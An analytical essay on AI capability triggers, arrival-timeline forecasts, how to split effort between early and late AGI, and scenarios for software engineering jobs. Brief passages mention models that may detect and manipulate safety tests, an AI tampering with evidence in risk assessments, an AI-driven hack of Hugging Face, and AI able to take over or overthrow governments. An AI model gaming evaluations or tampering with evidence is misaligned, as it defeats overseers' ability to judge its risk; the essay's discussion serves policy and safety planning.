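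A company could make such a trigger checkable by connecting the forecast to the safeguard's lead time. Suppose the safeguard takes 12 months to build, and p is the chance that the AI will reach the threshold within 12 months. Starting now costs C if the safeguard turns out to be unnecessary in that time, and waiting costs H if the ability arrives first. Starting now is the better bet when:

p > C / (C + H)

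The company should start when p reaches 10% if being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as starting too soon, and when p reaches 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. People would still argue about p, but the company would have to publish its estimate, and outsiders could later compare a series of these estimates with what happened.

It is also unclear what the November announcement obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. But the announcement treats the threshold as met based on an expectation, without identifying a model that has crossed it, and Anthropic does not count Mythos 5.2 as having done so.

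### Which evidence to wait for

Governments have less internal data than Anthropic and a wider range of decisions to make. Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise them to match each kind of policy to a different kind of evidence. Three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did the primary drafting of the April 2026 report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The advice rests more on argument than on new data, so it is best judged on its reasoning.

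Security measures should depend on what models have been shown to do, so a government needs access to models before release and staff able to test them. Building that capacity takes time. Sarma and colleagues advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous ability is much worse than building a testing centre too soon. This advice therefore also relies on a forecast, though only a rough one. The paper also says officials should ask whether an ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders, which depends on practical obstacles as well as on what the model can do.

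Governments can wait to see how AI affects the economy before they act, but the tools for responding must already be in place. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years to legislate and set up. A government could pass a law now that raises payments automatically as unemployment rises. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, though, retraining might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

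Support for research, computing infrastructure and training should not depend on a timeline, because research programmes and skilled people take years to develop, and stopping and restarting whenever forecasts change is expensive. This is a persuasive argument for stable support, but how much to spend still depends on what else the money could do.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people will dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments. Their own triggers, such as AI automating more than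 half of AI research, would only prompt planners to revise their assumptions.

Governments' lack of response when AI passed exams is weaker evidence against tripwires than it seems. No government had agreed beforehand to act when an AI passed a bar exam, so this shows only that milestones without commitments have little effect. Anthropic's record is stronger evidence. Its original policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached an early level of ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this level did not require them, and made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. That decision may well have been correct, but the company bound by a trigger should not be the only one able to change it.

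A workable compromise is to make the inexpensive steps automatic and leave the expensive ones to judgement. Whenever a model crossed a threshold, the developer could have to get an outside review, notify the government and publish a decision within a set time. People who had seen the evidence would still choose whether to halt training, but they would have to make that choice.

### A measure that rivals can share

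Anthropic's policy makes its strictest promises depend on what competitors do, so several companies would need to agree on a threshold and measure it the same way. Their published thresholds differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues find no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

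On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to define the limits.

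A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely continuations each time. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Measuring it takes little compute, needs no human graders and is less prone to saturation than most benchmarks. Companies would need to use the same secret text, because a model that has already seen a text predicts it too well, and adjust for the different ways their models divide text into pieces.

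Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model a far better programmer without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put its computing power into reinforcement learning instead. The model's perplexity would stay the same while it became more dangerous. I think this objection rules out using perplexity alone, though it could still be useful as one of several measures.

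AI developers have strong reasons to change what they are measured on, and the AI may too. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become able to detect and manipulate tests. By the time AI can automate research, it may also have produced much of the evidence in the company's risk assessments, so reviewers would have to consider whether the AI had tampered with it.

Using several measures makes gaming harder, but it also changes how often action is triggered. If five independent measures each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, and any one can trigger action, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If all five must agree, a company can avoid the trigger by keeping a single score low. Requiring a review when any two measures reach their thresholds, and having an outside body decide what follows, would reduce both problems.

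### Leaving time for the safeguards

A valid trigger is still useless if it comes too late, and a fixed safety margin gives less warning when progress is faster. Anthropic's early policy required a sixfold margin in scale between models that had passed its tests and the dangerous level. If scale grows ninefold a year, as in the company's example, that margin lasts nearly ten months. At twice the rate, it lasts less than five. Anthropic found in 2024 that its tests could not establish such a margin with confidence, and dropped the requirement. London's engineers can work back from a threshold because they know roughly how fast the sea is rising, but AI developers are still unsure how far away the threshold is and how fast they are approaching it.

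Starting the slowest safeguards before the trigger reduces the damage. Anthropic launched its security research projects by April 2026, seven months before it announced that it had met the threshold they were meant for. Its policy also suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards. An early threshold could prompt developers to start the slowest work, such as protecting against state-backed theft, at a point when a false alarm would do little harm.

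Checking also takes time. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each can be up to 30 days out of date when it appears. METR's view that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July became public on 5 November, almost four months later. If the company was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made the equivalent of more than seven months of earlier progress during that time.

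## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A company can wait to take a costly precaution until its AI reaches a threshold, but most people who want to prepare for advanced AI have to choose their work long before then. A ten-year project will finish too late if AI transforms the world in two years, while a project designed for the next 12 months may be of little use if AI takes another 15 years. The right mix of short and long projects depends partly on when AI will arrive, and informed people disagree about that by decades.

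### What forecasters expected in 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

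The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that advanced AI does not arrive this century. With that included, someone who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of arrival at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only by the late 2050s.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Under the test he proposes in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the system must pass on all those tasks, and teams with full access must then search for months without finding a weak point. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

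Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. Different definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. Ord's threshold is not obviously easier to reach than the panel's, yet his median is about 20 years earlier than the date the panel's answers imply.

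Late median forecasts from such panels deserve some scepticism. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Still, forecasters who underestimate progress on software tests may be right that AI needs decades to outdo professionals in every office job.

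Individual forecasts also move a lot. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), though he acknowledges that he words some of his warnings to get governments to take AI seriously. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a group of forecasters, only one of whom moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did so.

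### Ord's case for a wide spread

Ord gives two reasons for spreading probabilities over many years. The first is that anyone who gives a narrow range is treating well-informed people who disagree as almost certainly mistaken, although those people see things more clearly about half the time. The second is that people known for short or long timelines usually hold wide spreads. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord read it in March, gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later years. A plan for only the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

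This argument does not determine where the middle of the spread should be. Many forecasters moved to earlier dates after METR's November report on Anthropic, which came out after Ord gave his figures. Someone convinced by the report can accept his reasoning and still give the next two years far more weight than he does.

In the Forethought essay, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much. He also recommends keeping some work whose benefits come late, and planning it for a different world. By 2035, a financial crash could have led to new companies replacing today's leading ones, China could have built its own advanced chip industry,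 and mass unemployment could have made strict AI laws popular. Such work should therefore not depend on who runs today's companies and governments.

Ord once thought there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He estimates a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within the five years a book needs, so the book would still have 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to come in time.

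### From one book to any project

The same calculation works for any project. For each possible arrival year, a planner estimates how likely that year is and how much good the project will do if AI arrives then, multiplies the two and adds up the results:

expected value = sum over all years of (chance AI arrives in that year × value of the project in that case)

Ord's book has no value if AI arrives in the first five years and full value afterwards. With a 20% chance of arrival in those five years, its expected value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × full value. The values in this example are invented. Most projects are less clear-cut. A crisis plan for officials is most useful if AI comes soon, and it goes out of date. A new research field achieves nothing for years and then grows.

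| Project | AI within 3 years | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 12 years | Later | Expected value, Ord's spread | Expected value, early spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis plan | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Book | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Research field | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 9.2 | 3.2 |

The first spread puts the chances for the four periods at 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%, which fits Ord's published figures. The second is for someone who expects AI much sooner, with chances of 50%, 15%, 20% and 15%. The research field is worth more than twice as much as the crisis plan under the first spread, but under the second the crisis plan is worth more than twice as much as either slow project.

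If q is the chance that AI arrives before a slow project produces its benefits, the project has to do more than 1 / (1 − q) times as much good as a quick one to be the better choice. That threshold is 1.25 times when q is 20%, twice at 50% and 20 times at 95%. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord argues that losing 20% or even 50% of a project's value matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. This argument holds for many people who expect AI soon, but hardly ever for someone who is nearly certain of it.

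Immediate work is less likely to come too late, and each person's contribution also counts for more now because fewer people work on AI safety and governance than probably will later. Ord thinks this second effect is sometimes larger. After allowing for both, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

### Influence in early and late worlds

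People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about how much anyone could achieve in each world. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, calls this leverage, the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given time. Suppose early work achieves *a* in an early world and nothing in a late one, and late work achieves *b* in a late world and nothing in an early one. Early work is better when the chance of early arrival exceeds *b* / (*a* + *b*). If early work has three times the leverage of late work, any chance above 25% is enough. At Ord's 20% for the next five years, early work would need more than four times the leverage.

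Effort aimed at early arrival may achieve more than effort aimed at late arrival. If advanced AI arrives early, few people would be working on the problem, and governments would have spent little on safety research and signed no binding agreements. The danger that AI takes over is probably greater when progress is sudden, so there is more risk to reduce. Planners also know which companies and officials they would be dealing with. Work aimed at early arrival often remains useful if AI arrives late, because the people who do it gain skills and can move to other problems.

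The November evidence has made this case more urgent. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that most people doing non-technical work in AI safety have plans that won't pay off in the next six to 12 months, and that they should change them.

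Jurkovic recommends persuading AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments, and lobbying California for a law or executive order requiring them to do so. Lobbying in Washington would become worthwhile after an incident about ten times as severe as this year's AI-driven hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Technical staff could gather evidence of risk and develop the measurements that a pause would depend on. *It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, goes further and urges listeners to change jobs now because 2027 may be the last year in which most people can make a difference.

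Jurkovic's strategy would also change the probabilities it is based on. A successful pause delays AI's arrival, which makes slow work on AI safety more valuable. The pause is worth little if nobody uses the extra time. Early campaigning and long-term research therefore depend on each other more than one would think from the argument over timelines.

MacAskill and Taylor, writing in January, compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each is. They first respond to the case for early work by arguing that money, staff and knowledge can grow before a later arrival. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as it can with limited resources, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and others would probably also spend more by then,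 leaving fewer neglected problems. Safety researchers might have less influence, because many now work at or with the leading companies, and by 2045 the leading projects could belong to governments or to China.

They also reply that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities, including the chance that no tiny group seizes power and the chance that people with good enough values end up with influence. Taylor got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while MacAskill got 0.044 and 0.068. Taylor's estimates are about four to five times MacAskill's, but only the ratio between the two years matters here, and their ratios are closer. Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk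 of takeover by one percentage point in a 2035 world should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

Taylor describes several of the inputs as "illegible guesses", and both authors say that making the estimates on a different day could have reversed the order. Their scores are lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more power by 2045. A reader who doubts that would get a different ranking. The calculation still helps show what someone has to believe to favour one period.

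The note recommends planning for different timelines depending on the kind of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, where skilled people would be scarcer than money. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques also suit short timelines. Funders should focus more on 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly, and because they may later be able to hire human-level AI to do a great deal of research. Teaching school and university students, supporting politicians at the start of their careers and building up AI safety research in China also take longer to produce benefits. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for 2045 to people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as making coups harder.

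### One person's choice and a community's portfolio

One person usually does best by focusing on either early or late arrival. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. Someone who already advises a minister can act next month. A 16-year-old can't, but may be very influential in 15 years.

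A whole community should spread its effort because the first few people on a problem usually achieve more than the next few. If every doubling of effort on a problem adds the same amount of value, the best split is proportional to probability times leverage. With a 20% chance of early arrival and three times as much leverage in early worlds, early work has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and late work has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so early work should get 43% of the effort. If the chance of early arrival is 60%, early work's share rises to 82%, leaving 18% for late work.

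So a person's best choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. If nearly all of a community has moved to work aimed at the next 12 months, the next person may do more good on a ten-year project, even if early arrival is likely. Nobody seems to have measured how effort is currently divided. Ord suspects that AI safety specialists have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, but he isn't sure, and Delaney suggests researching the split. Without that measurement, general appeals to shift effort in either direction are partly guesswork.

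### Probabilities or robustness

All these calculations assume that people can give meaningful probabilities for AI's arrival. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that anyone can give a sensible figure for the chance that AI kills everyone. Forecasters improve when they define an outcome, set a deadline and wait to see what happens, which nobody can do with human extinction. He sees more promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, because people can observe these and may learn from them about the larger risks.

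His objection is weaker for arrival dates because people will be able to check them. But transformative AI will arrive only once, and one event can't show whose probability estimate was better. This is why planners at GO-Science and RAND prefer measures that work across many futures.

Ord's approach has a good answer to this, because anyone who refuses a five-year project in case AI comes first is already acting as if early arrival is likely enough to outweigh the project's benefits. Stating the probability lets other people challenge it. Ord also says it is a common mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one with the greatest impact. People imagine feeling like a "chump" after spending years on something that AI has made obsolete, but the choice may still have been right when they made it. This criticism does not apply to the water planners' regret rule, which measures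 losses rather than feelings, but that rule still does not take into account how likely each future is.

The two methods often lead to the same decision. In the invented example below, a foundation decides how much of its money to spend in 2027.

| Choice | Value if AI arrives early | Value if AI arrives late | Expected value at 20% early | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 6 | 8.4 |
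| Spend half | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Save everything | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

A planner who won't assign probabilities would spend half, because that choice is never more than three points worse than the best one. A planner who does assign them would also spend half if the chance of early arrival is between 30% and 62.5%. Within that range, people can act without agreeing on the exact figure.

The methods also lead to the same choice when a measure takes few resources and helps in every scenario, and when everyone's probabilities are on the same side of the break-even point. For example, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Erdil sees about a 20% chance and expects full automation around 2040. Both nevertheless think society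 needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty may be necessary. They disagree about pausing now, which Erdil considers too early.

Robustness is also a better test for a portfolio than for each project in it. Ord's book fails completely if AI comes next year, and a lobbying campaign for 2027 may achieve nothing if AI comes in 2045. A planner who required every project to do acceptably well in both cases would reject the book and the campaign, although together they cover more possible arrival dates than either does alone.

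Maximizing expected value and choosing a robust plan lead to different choices when someone is confident and the decision is hard to reverse. In the example, a foundation that gives early arrival an 80% chance should spend everything if it trusts that figure. Spending half instead lowers its expected value from 8.4 to 7, but leaves it with 7 points instead of 2 if AI arrives late. Given how far forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026, that is a reasonable trade for a foundation. It is less clearly worthwhile for a single researcher, whose colleagues can cover the other possibility.

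## Scenarios for the future of software engineering

Software developers face the same choice between quick and slow investments. Students choosing a degree, companies deciding whether to train beginners and researchers starting a four-year project all need to consider how much work AI agents will leave for people. Several authors have written scenarios to help them. The most radical, published in November 2026, doesn't specify when its events would happen.

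### Engineering the process instead of the product

*Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026) takes a present trend to its extreme and describes four stages of software development. In the past, people did all the work, from finding out what customers needed to writing the code. At present, AI does single tasks such as coding and code review, but people still run the process. In the third stage, "the future", a company has written its process down as documents and "skills", which are instructions that agents can carry out. The agents and their instructions form a software engine that turns a customer's requirements into a working system and maintains it. In the "end state", the product contains its own engine and changes itself when users ask.

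People would then maintain the engine. If a product failed, they would find and correct the skill that caused the failure. Leon Osterweil argued in 1987 that development processes could be programs, but such programs needed exact instructions and left any gaps to people. AI agents can follow incomplete instructions in ordinary language and fill the gaps themselves, which makes the scenario possible but also makes the results less predictable.

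The researchers assume that AI remains affordable and that, for some kinds of systems, an engine becomes as reliable as people and cheaper, and hands over whatever it can't do. This doesn't require complete automation. Safety-critical systems might follow later or never.

A company can turn the condition about cost into a calculation. Suppose a request costs H when people handle it, an engine's attempt costs E, checking the result costs V, and the engine succeeds with probability p. If it fails, people do the whole job. The engine is cheaper on average when:

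p > (E + V) / H

If H is $1,000, E is $50 and V is $300, the engine has to succeed more than 35% of the time. Halving the price of the engine lowers this only to 32.5%, while halving the cost of checking lowers it to 20%. The calculation assumes that the checks catch every failure, so it is a poor guide for medical devices or aircraft. But it shows that cheaper checking could bring the scenario about sooner than better agents would. Practitioners also see checking as an obstacle. According to Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), it was the most repeated theme at a June retreat of senior technologists, and agents were producing code far faster than teams could learn to trust it.

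### Four interviews and six criteria

Nobody can observe this future yet, so the researchers used scenario validation, in which experts judge whether a scenario is a sound basis for decisions. They interviewed four managers for 40 to 60 minutes each, described the four stages, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. The managers work in financial technology (A), medical technology (B), the car industry (C) and telecommunications (D).

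| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: it could possibly happen | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Consistency: its parts fit together | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Utility: it helps with decisions | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Novelty: it challenges conventional wisdom | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 for the future, 5 for the end state |
| Differentiation: it differs from how people work now | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Desirability | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

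C agreed that software engineering would become automatic "in some way" but doubted that engineers can write down everything they know. C cited the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. For example, people who program with AI talk about "taste", a feel for what users will like that nobody has managed to put into instructions. C thought that AI based purely on language might not be enough.

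The researchers answer that an engine must hand over to a person wherever such knowledge is needed. This preserves the scenario but makes it harder to refute, because its defenders can call any failure a handover. If engines handed over most requests, software engineering would look much as it does now. The prototype the researchers plan to build for a limited class of systems would be a better test. It should show how reliably an engine performs each activity and which skills the researchers could not write down.

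A found the scenario entirely plausible but rated its desirability only 3, because people would lose jobs. C wanted it but did not find it plausible, so neither was simply predicting what they hoped for. B thought the vision might repel people committed to traditional engineering, and C considered the path more useful to study than the end point.

A scenario can be plausible without being likely. The researchers defined plausibility as the possibility that the scenario happens, which they call "a deliberately low bar". Suppose an interviewee sees a 90% chance that AI stays affordable, a 60% chance that engines then become reliable enough, a 50% chance that companies can also write down enough of what their engineers know, and a 70% chance that customers and regulators accept the result. The chance of all four is about 19%, but the interviewee could still give the scenario a 5 for plausibility.

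The ratings are weak evidence for other reasons too. The researchers chose interviewees by availability, and three of the four have jobs devoted to AI. The person who presented the vision also collected the ratings, which may have raised them. The interviewees rated the vision before the researchers had added some of its qualifications, and they heard no opposing scenario. One would have been a useful check, because experts in the transport workshops mostly shifted their views toward the scenario they had worked on. The researchers consider the interviewees' reasoning, especially their dissent, more informative than the scores.

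### How much of it already exists

Parts of the third stage already exist. Services such as Lovable and Replit Agent build and update simple web applications from plain-language requests, and working this way has been described as already "a convention" for new products. The researchers also name two signposts: whether organisations test and version skills as they do code, and whether they fix faults in the skills instead of the products.

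Thoughtworks reports something close to the second scenario. The best teams at the retreat let agents fail, then had them review the session and propose changes to their own instructions, which people periodically pruned. In one experiment, agents fixed fewer than half of a program's structural flaws when given ordinary automatic warnings, and about 90% when the warnings came as step-by-step instructions. But shared skills decayed if nobody owned them, and participants could not agree on who should. These accounts come from attendees, and Thoughtworks is a consultancy with an interest in the subject.

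Engines do best where a complete test already exists. One participant's team used AI to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, in three days for about $5,000, and it passed the official test suite for its language. Few customers can supply a test like that. D wants engines to be as reliable as compilers, which is a demanding standard, since an engine that got 99% of changes right would have only a 37% chance of making 100 changes without a mistake (0.99^100). On very long tasks, the leading agents of June 2026 still failed more than 70% of the time.

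Frattini and colleagues call their method extrapolation, but they extend only a direction, AI's move from coding towards design and requirements. They have no measured rate, so the method gives no date. The third stage is a scenario, with stated assumptions and observations that would count against it. The end state is closer to speculation, because both signposts concern the third stage. The researchers do name a benefit of the end state, that a product could adapt to its users immediately. They also suggest that the software industry might shrink to a few companies that maintain engines, but only if economies of scale favour a small number of them.

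The same group had drawn a different conclusion in April. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineering will expand to cover prompts, workflows, controls and organisational routines. It also argues that if more people can create software, there will be more hidden dependencies and uneven quality, and so more work for engineers. The two papers agree about what engineers will work on but differ on how many will be needed. The distinction matters to anyone choosing a career, because evidence that agents follow written skills well does not show how many engineers will be needed.

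Putting a date on a scenario does not necessarily help planners. *The World of Software 2036* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, is based on interviews with executives that spring. They expect customers to pay for results and firms that bill by the hour to struggle, though Bitkom notes that the answers are not statistically representative. Some of what the report describes, such as agents writing routine code and tests, is already normal, so the 2036 date is little help in deciding when to act. The date does let people check the claims in 2036, whereas people can always say that an undated scenario is yet to come.

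### O'Reilly's opposed futures

"What If? AI in 2026 and Beyond", an essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly from around the end of 2025, looks beyond software engineering to the wider economy. It contrasts an "economic singularity", in which AI does most mental work well enough to transform the economy within the decade, with AI as a normal technology that takes decades to spread. Its signs of a singularity include a capability jump that surprises insiders and job losses across many industries. Its signs of normal technology include AI that still needs constant human oversight and methods that work in coding but not in medicine or law.

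A sign is useful only if it is much more likely in one future than in the other. O'Reilly counted the fact that Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public before OpenAI as a very strong sign of normal technology. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A successful AI company might well sell shares in either future. If the chance of a sale is 90% in one future and 80% in the other, a planner who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of the first only from 50% to 53% after seeing a sale. Progress in coding is also a poor sign, as the essay recognises, because coding suits current AI unusually well.

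The second half consists of ten "what if" questions. Each begins with a "vector", a trend already visible, extends it into a scenario, and ends with a robust strategy. The eighth question is what happens if vibe coding is just the start. In vibe coding, people who cannot program describe the app they want and AI builds it. The vector is that companies such as Anthropic and Cursor are changing programming from writing code to managing logic and workflow. In the scenario, the barrier to creating software drops to zero, and people make apps for a single meeting or family holiday. The strategy is to build tools that contain knowledge others lack, because once anyone can get code, the value lies in knowing what to ask for.

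The scenario was right about the direction of change, and much of it has happened, but the barrier to making software has not dropped to zero. Running software safely has also not become easier as quickly as making it has. At the retreat, participants described an accountant who built an app with an AI assistant and exposed customer data to the open internet through a connection the AI had suggested.

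The strategy suits some futures better than others. If AI spreads slowly, people who understand a hospital's or a warehouse's problems will stay valuable. If AI can do most mental work, it may be able to interview the users and work out what they need. Putting knowledge into a tool also means writing it down, and written knowledge is the kind AI reproduces most easily. The three-level rule discussed at the retreat is more robust: anyone may build an app for personal use, team apps require training, and company-wide apps require professional engineers. An organisation can adopt this rule in either future, because a data leak does as much harm in both.

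Four of the other scenarios are set in 2026, and the outcome of two is fairly clear. In one, language models reach a plateau, but METR's measurements suggest they have not. In the other, the AI investment bubble bursts, which had not happened by mid-November. However, Gioino (2026), in *Economic expansions don’t die of old age; they’re murdered*, reports that economists still list debt-financed data centres among the threats to hiring in 2027. The essay's advice to diversify in case models stalled may still have been sensible.

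### Osmani's five pairs

In *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering*, published on 5 January, the programmer Addy Osmani (2026) asks five questions and gives two possible answers to each, followed by advice for junior and senior developers.

| Question | One outcome | The other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Junior jobs | Companies stop hiring beginners | Software spreads to farming, health care and other fields, creating new beginner jobs |
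| Skills | Programmers lose basic skills | Deep knowledge matters more, for judging AI's work |
| Role | Developers mostly audit what AI produces | Developers design systems and direct agents |
| Breadth | Narrow specialists lose their niche | People with one deep skill and wide knowledge do well |
| Education | Degrees remain the standard but lag behind | Short courses, portfolios and employer training replace them |

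Each of these short scenarios has a mechanism, and most of the pairs can come true together. Both scenarios for the developer's role already have. ITPro's *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* reports that, of 1,000 developers in five countries, about 82% regularly use several agents on a task, and nearly seven in ten have overseeing agents as an explicit part of their daily work. They also spend more time than ever reviewing code. On skills, 63% said they learn less from hands-on coding, though a survey of opinions cannot show whether their ability has declined.

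Osmani ends by claiming that there "will always be demand for engineers who think holistically". This is speculation, because no observation could count against "always" and Osmani doesn't explain why AI could not learn to think that way too.

### Which outcome is arriving for juniors

On the future of junior developers, Osmani cited a Harvard study of 62 million workers. It found that when companies adopt generative AI, employment of junior developers falls by 9% to 10% within six quarters, while employment of senior developers hardly changes. But Osmani also cited a US government projection that software jobs would grow by about 15% from 2024 to 2034.

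The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* now gives a lower projection of 10% growth from 2025 to 2035, or 185,400 more jobs. The projection is an extrapolation, and the bureau generally adjusts for new technology only conservatively, for instance when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change (*Employment Projections*, 2026). According to slides published by the National Academies, the bureau's methods are not designed for extremely rapid change.

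A projection of total software employment would also miss a collapse in junior hiring. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a large payroll sample in November 2022. If they hold a similar share of software jobs, losing a fifth of those jobs would reduce the total by only about 1.5%, which ordinary growth would hide.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses that payroll data to compare young workers' employment across occupations, grouped by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the first group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It arose mainly because companies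 hired fewer young people, as Osmani had suspected. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The Stanford team also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. This is indirect evidence for C's view that some engineering knowledge is hard to write down.

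It is still unclear whether AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the differences began before ChatGPT. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The last result suggests that the problem extends beyond software, and it gives little support so far to the hope that other industries will hire the beginners.

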